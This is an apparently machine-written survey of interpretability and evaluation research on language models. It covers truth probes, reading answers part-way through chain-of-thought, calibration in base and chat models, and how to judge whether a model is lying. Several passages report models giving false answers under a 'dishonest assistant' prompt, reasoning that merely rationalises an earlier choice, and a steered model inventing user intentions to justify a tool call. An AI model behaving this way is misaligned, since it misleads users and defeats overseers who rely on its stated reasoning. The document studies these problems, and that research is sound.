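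*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found better transfer between types of truth, including definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. The probes failed on lies told to please a user and on lies in a setting that reverses which answer is expected. Probes trained on all the types together performed well again, which suggests that general truth directions exist alongside narrow ones. But a probe trained on one type of statement may not find the general direction, and a high AUC on similar test items won't show whether it did. Orgad and colleagues likewise found that their error detectors transferred only between tasks that need similar skills.

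Even on simple facts, the probe may be detecting recall. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divided wrong answers into those where the model has a strong but misleading association, as when it gives Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace, and those where it has little information about the subject and produces a plausible guess. It told them apart by blocking attention from the subject's name and measuring how much the output changed.

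For Llama-3-8B, probes distinguished right answers from guesses with an AUC of 0.91 to 0.93, depending on which internal values they read, but from misleading associations with an AUC of only 0.58 to 0.69. The probability of the answer did worse, at 0.86 for guesses and 0.49 for associations. The hidden states held a little more information about associations than the probability did, but not enough to rely on. Associations resembled right answers partly because of the method, which counted an error as an association only if it depended on the subject's name at least as much as the average right answer did. Changing the hidden states directly also showed that right answers and associations depended on similar parts of the network.

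A probe trained on ordinary facts could therefore give "arthritis" a high score after the question about knuckles, because the model recalls that association easily. These errors are also more common on subjects users are likely to ask about, making up 14% of Llama's answers about the most popular subjects and 1% of its answers about the least popular.

*LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) checked recall against the training data of the OLMo 2 models, which is public. For facts about subjects that are rare in that data, probes separated right from wrong with a score of 84%, while the models answered 54% of the questions correctly. This 30-point gap shrank in larger models, but it isn't the amount of hidden knowledge, because the two percentages measure different things. On events after the training data ended, the probe for the 32B model scored about 51% without examples in the prompt,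 compared with 71–78% on material from the training data. The test on later events was especially hard because it included only questions that the models always got wrong in open-ended form.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) argues that a model may have no reliable internal label for correctness, because it cannot directly check most facts against the world. The paper contrasts this with refusal, which the model itself determines and must therefore represent somewhere. Using hidden states improved the paper's predictions of correctness by at most 3 points over prompt features, which was within the noise, and made them 2.5 points worse for one group of questions.

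## Reading the answer part-way through written reasoning

Reasoning models are chat models trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to write out long working before they answer. A tester reading such a model's answer has to choose which token to read it at, as well as which readout to use. The same probe may give different answers at the end of the prompt, a third of the way through the working, and just before the reply. The choice of token matters because people want to use the working to learn how a model reached its answer, and they can't if the answer was already determined before the model wrote the working.

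### Three ways to read an unfinished solution

In forced answering, the tester cuts off the model's written reasoning after a sentence, adds the marker that closes the reasoning, and supplies the start of a reply, such as "Therefore, the final answer is". Repeating this after every sentence shows how the answer changes as the reasoning proceeds. Like any supplied opening, this makes the model choose immediately. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* that the model might otherwise have continued reasoning.

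A tester can instead leave the text unchanged and train a probe to predict the model's eventual answer, right or wrong, from the hidden states up to that point. In the third method, another language model, called a monitor, reads only the question and the unfinished working and judges whether the working has reached an answer. If a probe or a forced answer gives the final answer long before the monitor can, the model's internal states contain that answer well before the text shows it.

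### Easy questions and hard ones

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared all three methods on two large open-weight reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS (120 billion). They took easier questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, and harder ones from GPQA Diamond, and used Gemini-2.5-Flash as the monitor.

An ordinary probe on a single token mostly failed. On MMLU-Redux, it recovered R1's final answer 31.9% of the time, averaged over all positions in the working. An attention probe, which reads every token so far and learns how much weight to give each one, reached 88.0%. In its simplest form, it computes

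$$P(\text{final answer}) = \text{softmax}\left(W \sum_{t} a_t h_t\right)$$

where $h_t$ is the hidden state at token $t$, the weights $a_t$ add up to 1, and $W$ turns the weighted average into one score per option. The same kind of probe trained on random labels scored 28.2%, so the probe was not simply solving the questions itself.

On MMLU-Redux, the attention probe and the forced answer both predicted the final answer with high accuracy from the start of the reasoning, while the monitor could do so only later. On GPQA Diamond, all three methods started much lower and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues describe the starting accuracy as near chance, but for R1 the probe, the forced answer or both already matched the final answer on about 60% of the questions. With two independent random guesses among four options, at least one would match 44% of the time.

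To summarise the pattern, they measured how differently the monitor's accuracy and the other methods' accuracy rose as the working went on:

| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

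A value near 0 means the answer became visible in the text at the same rate as it became readable inside the model. Boppana and colleagues call the reasoning "performative" when the value is high and "genuine" when it is low. The contrast is clear for R1 but weaker for GPT-OSS. Some of the gap on easy questions probably comes from the monitor's instructions, which were to reply "N/A" rather than guess too early.

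One question asked what people meant by the term "New World Order". R1's probe gave option B more than 90% from the first step onwards, even while the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On a question about the programming language Python, the probe first favoured the answer for an older version, then switched at about the point where the model noted the difference between versions. In 215 of 522 traces, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. These traces contained fewer than half as many reconsiderations and changes of direction per step as the rest (0.020 compared with 0.045), which suggests that a phrase like "wait" often reflects real uncertainty. However, these phrases did not consistently coincide with changes in the probe.

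The answer also became readable earlier in larger models. On MMLU-Redux, the probe's accuracy for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to imitate R1 started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the written reasoning. Which questions count as easy or hard therefore changes as models improve. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models are solving more hard problems without visible reasoning.

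### When forced answers stop changing

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, forced an answer after every sentence of reasoning. After smoothing out brief changes that reversed within a few sentences, they report that Qwen3-4B's answer changed on only 32% of questions, and that the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change.

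These averages combine very different tasks. After smoothing, Qwen3-4B's answer never changed on 98.8% of the questions about which tool to use, 67.0% of the multiple-choice questions and 63.0% of the search queries. On mathematics problems with numerical answers, it never changed on only 23.5%. The title describes tool selection well but not mathematics, where the model's final answer usually differed from the one it would have given at the start.

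The text after the last change is also weaker evidence than it seems. If an answer changes once, at a random point, half of the working will follow the change on average. Datta and colleagues found about the same proportion across tasks and models. Nobody can tell that a change is the last one until the working ends. Their stopping rule provides better evidence. It is a probe that predicts from the current hidden state whether the answer will change again. On Qwen3-4B, it saved about 500 tokens per question and lowered accuracy by less than 2%.

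Scalena and colleagues looked for the "commitment boundary", the sentence after which the model's confidence in its answer rises most. They kept only solutions where the working helped, excluding every question the model answered correctly without it. On competition mathematics, the largest jump for gpt-oss-20b was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so confidence usually rose in one step. The boundary came after 13–23% of the working for a Gemma 4 model and 43–68% for gpt-oss-20b.

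They then altered some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's working on harder mathematics problems and made the model answer again. When they altered 20% of the numbers before the boundary and removed everything after it, the model gave its original answer in 61% of runs. When they kept the whole text and altered 20% of the numbers after the boundary, it did so in 95%. With half of the numbers altered, the figures were 27% and 72%. The early working clearly mattered more, but the later text had some effect, since altering half of its numbers changed the answer in 28% of runs. The comparison also favours a higher figure for the later alterations, because the model could still see the intact early working.

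Other studies disagree about how often a model has its answer before it writes any reasoning. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a forecasting model's immediate answer matched the one it usually gave after reasoning for 67% of questions, and reasoning improved accuracy by only 1.9 points on questions like those in its training. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), fewer than 5% of solutions that ended correctly already gave the right answer when stopped after the first step. The tasks may explain the difference, since forecasts, like the retail predictions, probably depend less on written steps than calculations do.

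### Tool decisions before any reasoning

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the hidden states of Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B to predict whether the model would call an external tool, such as a weather service, or reply without one. They used two sets of requests. Before the model had written any reasoning, the best probes predicted its choice with an AUC above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and request set, and above 0.95 in three. About 5% of the way through the reasoning, the AUC dropped, but it returned to nearly 1 by the end.

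They then computed a direction by subtracting the average hidden state for "no tool" from the average for "tool". Adding this direction to the model's hidden states or subtracting it from them, a technique called steering, flipped the model's behaviour in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the requests. Steering with a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped none. In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. The model normally replied that it couldn't play music. With steering, it wrote an argument that setting the volume was the correct action and set it to 100.

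The written reasoning often changed to fit the choice that steering imposed. When steering pushed Qwen3-4B towards calling tools on one set of requests, two other language models gave the same classification to 58 of the flipped replies. In 53 of those, Qwen3-4B had invented facts or user intentions to support the tool call.

This shows that the direction affects the choice, but not that the model had made the choice before reasoning. Esakkiraja and colleagues took the direction from states before the reasoning but kept adding it while the model wrote, so it could have acted on any later step. The probe might also have relied on features of the request more than on a decision. In one of the two sets, requests that needed a tool and requests with no suitable tool came from different collections, so a probe could do well by telling the collections apart.

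A decision can form late in the reasoning. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied a model that chooses whether to act, and compared probes on its hidden states with a classifier that saw only the text. The text classifier predicted the choice with an AUC of 0.631. The probes' AUC stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 through the first three quarters of the reasoning, no better than the text classifier's within the margin of error, and jumped to 0.976 only at the end.

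### The option about to be mentioned

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, raise the more basic objection that a probe may be detecting the option the model is about to mention rather than its final answer. Written reasoning often mentions several options before the final answer, and just before the model writes "B", its hidden state has to contain whatever is needed to produce "B".

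To separate the two, they stopped just before the model first mentioned a wrong option, at a point where it had not yet named the right one. They trained one probe to predict the option it was about to mention and another of the same kind to predict its final answer. On a synthetic logic puzzle, they used only solutions that ended correctly:

| Model | Next mention (baseline) | Final answer (baseline) |
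|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.6% (23.4%) | 22.1% (18.6%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.7% (24.4%) | 24.0% (19.2%) |

The final answer was barely readable in either model. In Qwen3.5-4B, a probe recovered it 18.2% of the time sixteen tokens before the conclusion first named it, but 85.7% of the time one token before. A tester who read only that last token might think the probe had found a decision. When Han and colleagues added a weak artificial signal for an answer to the hidden states, the probes could detect it, so they were not simply unable to detect answers, although a real signal might take another form.

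They also tried and failed to reproduce the early readings from *Reasoning Theater* on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. A quarter of the way through the model's reasoning, their probe recovered the letter of its final answer 29.4% of the time, compared with 26.7% for always choosing the most common letter. The probe reached 91.5% only at the end. Just before the model first mentioned an option it would not end up choosing, the probes recovered that option 79.4% of the time and the final letter 30.3% of the time.

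Han and colleagues don't count this experiment as evidence for their main claim because one of its controls failed. A probe trained on shuffled labels still predicted the next option 42.6% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, because models tend to discuss options in alphabetical order. They also used one much smaller model, and their probe read only the last 64 tokens instead of the whole text. The shorter window may be the main reason for the failure. Boppana and colleagues tested the same 7B model on the same questions with a probe that read all the text so far, and recovered the final answer 64.5% of the time, although that figure averages over all positions in the reasoning, including the easy ones near the end.

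The order reversed when Han and colleagues switched to a probe that read the whole text, using Qwen3-8B and MMLU questions. At positions where the next mention differed from the final answer, the probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 62.8 points, while the probe for the next mention beat its own baseline by 23.0. The final answer was readable even before the reasoning had mentioned any option, at 40.2 points above its baseline. They could not tell whether the model, the task, the positions or the probe caused the reversal, because some probes failed to train in the experiment designed to separate these factors.

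The objection therefore applies strongly to a probe placed just before an option's name, and much less to one that reads the whole text of an easy question. In the "New World Order" example, a probe that tracked which option would be mentioned next should have moved from option to option as the model discussed them, but the actual probe stayed on B. Fitting a second probe to predict the next option mentioned is an easy way to check this across a whole test.

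### Telling a decision from a guess

A probe that reads the final answer early may have found a good first guess rather than a decision, and the written reasoning may have reached the same answer independently. Suppose that, on questions with four options, the first guess is right 80% of the time and the reasoning is independently right 90% of the time. If the wrong answers are spread evenly, the two will agree on about 73% of questions. A high rate of agreement is therefore weak evidence that the early answer shaped the later one.

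Questions that the model gets wrong are more informative, because two unconnected attempts are less likely to make the same mistake. On the 102 questions that Qwen3-8B answered wrongly, Han and colleagues' probe gave the model's own answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5%. But a misconception stored in the weights could cause the same error in both the guess and the written reasoning, so agreement on errors doesn't prove that the two are connected.

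A tester can also change the working to see whether the early answer stays the same. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, did this with five instruction-tuned models on four kinds of yes-or-no question. On questions about whether a sentence contains an anachronism, before the model wrote any working, probes predicted its final answer with an AUC of at least 0.988. Replacing the working with an ellipsis rarely changed the answer, so the models usually didn't need it. But inserting a mistake that implied the opposite answer changed more than half of the answers in every model.

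The most direct test would change the hidden state before the written reasoning starts, leave everything after it alone, and check whether the final answer changes. Cox and colleagues also flipped many answers by steering, but they too kept steering throughout the reply, including at the answer itself. They had little success with the one reasoning model they tried. A failed intervention is also hard to interpret. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) could decode the carried digits in addition problems from a model's hidden states, but replacing those states with ones from a problem with the opposite carry never produced the expected sum in 64 attempts. The model may not use the information in that form, or the intervention may have missed the right place.

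Sampling the same question repeatedly avoids some of these difficulties. The hidden state just before the written reasoning begins is identical for every sample, so if half the samples end in A and half in B, the answer was not yet settled at that point, even if a probe predicts one. If all the samples end in A, the answer was predictable, though the model may still have needed the reasoning to compute it.

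Later in the text, the tester also has to check that the working hasn't already stated the answer. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, found that 56% of one small model's replies to logic questions gave the correct conclusion before the line marked "FINAL ANSWER". A probe placed just before that line would often be reading a conclusion already written in the text. Kirin therefore also applied the probe to only the first 48 tokens of replies that had not yet stated an answer, and compared right and wrong replies to the same question so the difficulty of the question could not explain the result. The probe scored the right reply higher in 74% of 73 pairs. This suggests that the start of the working contains some information about how it will end, but far from enough to treat the answer as settled.

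## How the readouts behave on base and chat models

The same readout can mean different things on a base model and on the chat model built from it, because a base model's probabilities describe how a document would continue, while the chat model's describe the reply that its later training favoured. This difference affects how much a tester can learn from a first token, agreement among samples, or a probability used as a measure of confidence.

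### What the probabilities describe

In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) gave the base model GPT-2 XL the start of a sentence in which Napoleon wins the Battle of Waterloo and retires to a French vineyard. The model continued "where he died in 1821". The year is right, but Napoleon lost the battle and died in exile on Saint Helena. The continuation is poor evidence that the model has the history wrong, because a document that starts this way is more likely to continue the story than to correct it.

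A base model's answer depends on who seems to have written the text in the prompt. It also depends on any solved examples, which indicate what kind of document this is and how reliable its author is. A tester who wants the model's best answer therefore has to write a prompt that a well-informed author would probably complete correctly.

Instruction tuning usually computes the loss only on the reply tokens, so it can change how well a model predicts the user's words. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, measured this in Gemma-2-2B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. Tuning barely changed the average probability of the reply tokens, except in Mistral, but it made the prompts less probable. When the loss also included the prompt tokens, the prompts became more probable in Gemma and Llama. A chat model's probabilities for text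 outside its own replies therefore come partly from pretraining, and tuning may have made them less accurate.

The conventionally tuned models often reacted more strongly than their base versions to typos, rewordings and changes of format, as measured by a sensitivity index. Llama-3-8B did so with each of the three sets of training data.

### Uncertainty that doesn't reach the text

Chen and colleagues' main experiment used a model that had never seen a chatbot's reply. They trained it from scratch, with 318 million parameters, on 1.56 billion tokens of classical Chinese, the literary language that Chinese authors used until the early twentieth century. They then measured its perplexity on descriptions of historical events:

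$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(x_i \mid x_1 \dots x_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 31 means that each token was, on average, about as hard to predict as a random draw from 31 equally likely tokens.

The average perplexity was 31.3 for 92 real events and 74.7 for 92 invented ones. It was highest, at 132.8, for 92 events that added an invented action to a real one. In one of these, the poet Su Shi passes the imperial examination of 1057, which really happened, and then presents the art of flight.

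This doesn't show that the model represents the invented events as false, because familiar combinations of words could explain much of the difference. A phrase from a real event, about the general Huo Qubing marching from Longxi, appears 40 times in the training text, while a phrase about a campaign against the Arab Empire never appears. The complete descriptions of real events appeared at most once, so the model hadn't simply memorised them. The groups also overlapped, with standard deviations of 26.3 for real events and 52.5 for invented ones.

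The model's text showed no matching uncertainty. Phrases such as "not known" and "never heard of" appeared at a rate of 8.3% on familiar questions and 3.5% on unfamiliar ones. Chen and colleagues trace this to a convention in the training text, where officials politely call themselves ignorant before giving a detailed answer. The model had seen examples of this convention for familiar kinds of question but not for questions about the internet. The difference is only suggestive because it comes from seven snapshots of a single training run.

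Four English GPT-2 models also distinguished real from invented events in their probabilities, but not clearly in their text. For GPT-2 XL, the largest, perplexity was 2.5 times as high on invented events as on real ones. It hedged on 4.7% of unfamiliar questions and 2.7% of familiar ones, a difference that chance could explain. Three Japanese models almost never hedged, and the two smaller ones didn't separate real from invented events by perplexity either.

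Chen and colleagues conclude that models need explicit training to say "I don't know" when appropriate. But they tested only small models, the largest with 1.56 billion parameters, and counted set phrases instead of judging whole replies. Larger base models may do better. Still, a confident tone in a base model's text is weak evidence of confidence, because the tone may come from the genre.

### How tuning narrows the start of a reply

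A chat model often begins its reply with something other than the answer, and tuning can make that opening almost certain. The Gemma4-31B experiment in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* forced both the base and tuned versions to start their solutions to GSM8K problems with less probable tokens.

| Version | Correct after the most probable first token | Correct after the 20th most probable |
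|---|---|---|
| Base | 70.0% | 55.3% |
| Tuned | 96.7% | 96.6% |

The base model gave more wrong answers after less probable openings, perhaps because these more often started documents that weren't careful solutions. The tuned model's accuracy barely changed, although its most probable opening had a probability of 0.995, about three million times that of the 20th most probable. Accuracy fell more in another tuned model, Qwen3.6-27B, from 96.4% with its most probable opening, which had a probability of 0.974, to 90.1% with its 20th.

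The tuned Gemma had gone through several stages of training, so the comparison can't show which one sharpened the first-token distribution. Reinforcement learning can contribute. In a separate experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the probability of the most common opening rose steadily during reinforcement learning. The method gives every token in a successful reply the same credit, including an opening such as "To" that did little to solve the problem. Successful replies start with the most common opening more often than with any other, so it has the most chances to gain probability.

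The narrowing extends beyond the first token. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured it with the branching factor, the effective number of plausible choices per token. For replies of $N$ tokens, it is

$$B = \exp\left(\frac{\text{entropy of the whole reply}}{N}\right)$$

In the Llama models tested, tuning reduced $B$ by a factor of 2 to 5 overall. At the start of a reply, it fell in some cases from 12 to 1.2. With 12 choices per token, the first five tokens can form about 250,000 sequences, compared with about 2.5 with 1.2 choices per token. Repeated samples from a chat model may therefore agree partly because they follow nearly the same path. Such agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among varied solutions.

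Giving a base model a short opening in the style of a chat model also reduced its branching factor. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that tuning mostly steers the model onto narrow paths that pretraining had already produced. A tester who supplies an opening to move a base model's answer to a convenient position can therefore also reduce the variety of everything that follows.

### Why base models can be calibrated over meanings

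Pretraining penalises a model for giving low probability to the actual next token, so it isn't obvious why a base model's confidence in the meaning of an answer should be accurate. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) propose an explanation in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They sample 50 replies to a question, group them by meaning, and treat the largest group's share as the model's confidence. If a model is calibrated over meanings, then, for example, its top answer is right on 70% of the questions where that answer has a 70% share.

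Their argument begins with a model that isn't calibrated. Suppose it gives the top answer 70% on a set of questions, but that answer is right on only 60% of them. The penalty would fall if the model made every wording $x$ of the top answer less probable by the same factor:

$$P'(x \mid q) \propto e^{\tau}\, P(x \mid q)$$

The weights of other texts stay the same, and then all the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. With $\tau = -0.44$, the top answer's share falls from 70% to 60%. The part of the average penalty that depends on this share falls from 0.696 to 0.673, and the part that depends on the choice of wording doesn't change. Nakkiran and colleagues prove in general that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no such adjustment, based only on its confidence, would lower its penalty.

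The next step is an assumption with only partial proofs. Pretraining spends a very long time reducing the penalty, so it should already have found any improvement that is easy for the model to learn.

The adjustment is easy when the model can estimate how likely it is to end up giving an answer. A model writes one token at a time, so it has to start raising or lowering the answer's probability at the first token, before the wording is settled. It needs the estimate to do that, but it doesn't need information about whether the answer is right. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if the model has such estimates at every token, a small extra calculation is enough to make the adjustment. They don't prove that training would produce this calculation.

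The theory makes three predictions:

- Base models should be calibrated when they answer immediately.
- Reinforcement learning and preference training can break calibration, because they reward replies instead of penalising improbable tokens.
- Written reasoning can break it even in a base model, because the model often can't predict its final answer before doing the work.

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. They used two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, including models with less than a billion parameters. Many of the chat models were not, and most of those were overconfident.

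The base model Mistral-7B was fairly well calibrated, and so was a version that had only instruction tuning, which uses the same kind of token penalty as pretraining. A third version, which had also had preference training, was much worse calibrated. To predict a chat model's calibration, a tester therefore needs to know which kinds of training it has had.

Base models were underconfident when they wrote out their reasoning on mathematics. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right, but often only a modest share of the samples gave it. That share therefore underestimated the chance that the answer was right.

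Nakkiran and colleagues tested the mechanism directly by training a small add-on for each of five Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from the question alone, the distribution of answers the model would give. They did this for short answers, full sentences and written reasoning. The models were better calibrated where the add-on could learn this distribution easily, as the theory predicts. But the hard cases were those with written reasoning and one tiny model writing full sentences, so the result may reflect some other difference between reasoning and answering directly.

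*Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) suggests that a model's confidence before reasoning can reveal very little. It tested a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct further trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning. Before the model wrote any working, its estimates of problem difficulty had an average AUC of 0.320 across four benchmarks, which is worse than guessing.

Even a well-calibrated base model can be confidently wrong about what happens if you crack your knuckles. The theory applies to questions and answers like those in the training text, and Nakkiran and colleagues expect TruthfulQA to be an exception because it asks about common misconceptions. Calibration is also an average over many questions, so good calibration on general trivia doesn't guarantee that an 80% probability on a particular question is reliable.

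### Confidence after chat training

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated the effect of tuning from that of the chat format. They read the probabilities of the answer letters A to D on MMLU for six base models and their tuned versions, and gave the tuned versions the questions both as plain text and in their chat template. They grouped the probabilities into ten bands, measured the gap between the probability and the share of correct answers in each band, and averaged the gaps.

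| Model | Base | Tuned, plain text | Tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6 points | 11.8 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 |

Tuning made calibration worse in every pair, and the chat template made it slightly worse still. But accuracy rose by an average of 3.7 points with tuning and another 1.1 with the template. A tuned model can therefore pick the right option more often than its base model while giving a less reliable estimate of how likely that option is to be right.

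Asking the models to judge an answer didn't remove the problem. For Gemma 3 27B, the calibration error of P(True) was 4.3 points in the base version and 31.8 in the tuned version with its chat template. P(True) also depended on who appeared to have given the answer. In the tuned models, it rose by an average of 15.8 points when Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues put an answer in the assistant's turn instead of the user's.

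They recommend presenting the model's answer as the user's, which improved calibration. But they showed each model all four options, so three quarters of the answers were wrong. On such a test, lowering an overconfident model's scores tends to improve calibration, even if the model gets no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Part of the cause may be what developers reward. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing instead can raise a model's score but never lower it.

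*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested whether base models, which are better calibrated, can judge their chat versions' answers. Across five Qwen3 models, the base models' probabilities were a worse guide to correctness than agreement among the chat model's own samples. This is compatible with the theory, which concerns a base model's confidence in answers it would give itself and doesn't imply that it can reliably score answers another model reached by long reasoning.

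### An error that came before chat training

Chat training doesn't cause every bias in a chat model. Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to all 1,200 logic questions, which looks like a result of training that rewards agreement. To check, Villuri and colleagues ran the test on base versions of two Qwen3 models.

The 0.6B base model already answered YES almost every time, so chat training didn't create this error. Like the tuned version, the base model had a good ranking but a bad cut-off. Its margin had an AUC of 0.91, and its threshold offset was 2.6, compared with 4.6 after tuning. The 4B base model avoided the error without chat training, with an offset of only −0.2 and an accuracy of 91.4%.

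The rise from 2.6 to 4.6 doesn't show that tuning made the bias worse, because the base models were given a document to complete and the tuned ones were given a chat. The prompt format strongly affects the small model. When the tuned 0.6B model received the base model's prompt, its AUC fell to 0.60, while the tuned 4B model still reached 0.981. These results cover one family of models and one kind of question, but they are a good reason to test the base version before attributing a bias to chat training.

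### The main error in each case

The logit lens and the tuned lens can also mislead on chat models because both estimate the next token, which at the end of a chat prompt may begin the model's usual opening instead of its answer. The table gives the main way each readout can mislead on each type of model.

| Readout | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| First token | A small model may favour one answer, or fail with option letters even when cloze scoring shows some knowledge | The reply may start with something else, leaving the options almost no probability |
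| Probability of offered answers | Common wordings and common mistakes score highly | The probabilities are often too extreme to use as chances of being right |
| One written answer | The model may continue a different kind of document or imitate a mistaken author | A confident reply may reflect what the judges preferred in training |
| Agreement among samples | After written reasoning, the top answer's share can be well below its chance of being right | The samples may follow nearly the same path and repeat the same mistake |
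| Middle layer decoded into words | Common words and default options can look like early answers | The decoded word may be the start of the reply instead of the answer |
| Probe | The probe learns from labelled examples that the model's output didn't have, so its advantage can look like hidden knowledge | The probe may detect the length or format of a reply instead of its correctness |

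## What each readout can show about honesty

A false reply may be a lie, but it may also be a mistake or a measurement error. Suppose a chat model tells a user that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. To call the reply dishonest, a tester has to establish three things:

- Belief: the model holds that the habit is harmless.
- Statement: the model asserts that it causes arthritis.
- Ownership: the assertion is the model's own, and not a prediction of what someone else would say.

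Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, start from a similar definition from philosophy, in which lying means stating something you believe to be false and intending the listener to accept it as true. If the model has learned only the popular belief about knuckles, its reply is inaccurate but honest.

### How a misreading can look like a lie

Evidence of what a model believes can come from a ranking of answers, a probe, or the model's reply to a neutral question, and each can be wrong. For example, a probe may have learned that right answers often contain words like "nothing". It will then favour "nothing in particular happens" whether or not the model has learned anything about joints, so a model that answers "arthritis" by mistake will seem to be lying. A probe can also hide a lie. If it favours "arthritis" only because the model recalls that answer easily, a model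 that gives that answer without believing it will seem honest.

A lie has to be a statement, and only text that the model writes to someone can be one. Likelihood scores measure the probability of an offered answer, so they can't show a lie on their own. A first-token readout can also record a statement the model never made, for example by counting the article "A" as a choice of option A. Even when the readout is correct, a wrong answer isn't necessarily a lie. Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to every logic question, and so got about half of them wrong, mostly because of a threshold offset.

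Ownership is the hardest of the three to establish. When GPT-2 XL continued the story in which Napoleon won at Waterloo, it was completing a document rather than making a claim of its own. Chat models are less clear-cut. If Marks and colleagues are right that a chat model predicts the speech of the Assistant character, we can't define the model's own statements as those that aren't predictions. A more workable test is whether the model is speaking as the Assistant to someone who will take its words at face value.

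By that test, a lie told on request is a doubtful case. In *Quantized but Deceptive?*, Fu, Long and colleagues (2025) told models "You are a dishonest assistant that always lies" and asked them to judge simple statements. The models often gave false answers, while their hidden states still separated true statements from false ones. This is good evidence that the models had the right belief and gave a false answer, but the user had asked for the falsehood and wasn't misled by it.

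### TruthfulQA, read three ways

Lin, Hilton and Evans wrote the 817 questions in *TruthfulQA* to draw out what they call imitative falsehoods, which are false answers that a model gives because people often write them. Testers read the answers in three ways:

- In generation, the model writes a reply, and a person or another model judges whether it is true and whether it is informative. "I have no comment" counts as true.
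- In MC1, the tester scores one right answer and several wrong ones by log-probability. The model gets the point if the right answer scores highest.
- In MC2, the tester scores several right and several wrong answers. The model's score is the right answers' share of the total probability.

One model can get three different results on the same question. Suppose that, after rescaling, two right answers have probabilities of .30 and .25, and two wrong ones have .35 and .10. The MC2 score is 55%, the sum for the right answers. The MC1 score is zero, because a wrong answer is the most probable. If the model instead writes "I don't know", its answer is scored as fully truthful.

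The choice can also reverse a comparison between models, as these results from Fu and colleagues show:

| Readout | Llama-2-13B chat | Llama-3.1-8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| MC1 | 33.5% | 38.6% |
| MC2 | 52.1% | 58.7% |
| Written answers, true | 67.8% | 60.1% |
| Written answers, informative | 57.5% | 27.5% |

Llama 3.1 ranks first on both likelihood scores and second on both measures of written answers. Decoding with DoLa, which contrasts late layers with early ones, lowered its MC1 score to 37.1% and raised its MC2 score to 66.5%. The written scores also depend heavily on the set-up. Yu and colleagues reported that 88.9% of the same Llama model's answers were true, compared with 60.1% here, probably because the two studies used different prompts or judges.

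The test became famous because larger models did worse on it in early results. Between the smallest and largest GPT-3 models, the share of true answers fell from 37.0% to 20.4%. Lin and colleagues argued that larger models had learned human misconceptions better. When they changed a few words to turn the questions into ordinary trivia, larger models did better, which supports this explanation. They had removed questions that the largest GPT-3 model reliably got right, which biased the test against that model. But GPT-Neo and GPT-J showed the same trend, and the questions were not selected using their answers.

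However, the small models often avoided false statements by saying little. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 14.2% in the smallest GPT-3 model to 18.2% in the largest. The prompt had a bigger effect than size. With a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, the largest model gave true answers 58.1% of the time, compared with 94% for a person. With a prompt that encouraged falsehood, the model's rate was 12.5%. The weights were the same in both cases, so neither figure is a fixed measure of the model's honesty.

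Larger models no longer do worse on TruthfulQA. According to *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a 2025 post by the benchmark's creators, the most capable models now often score highest, and base models also seem to improve with size. Chat models score well above base models of similar ability, so later training probably helps too.

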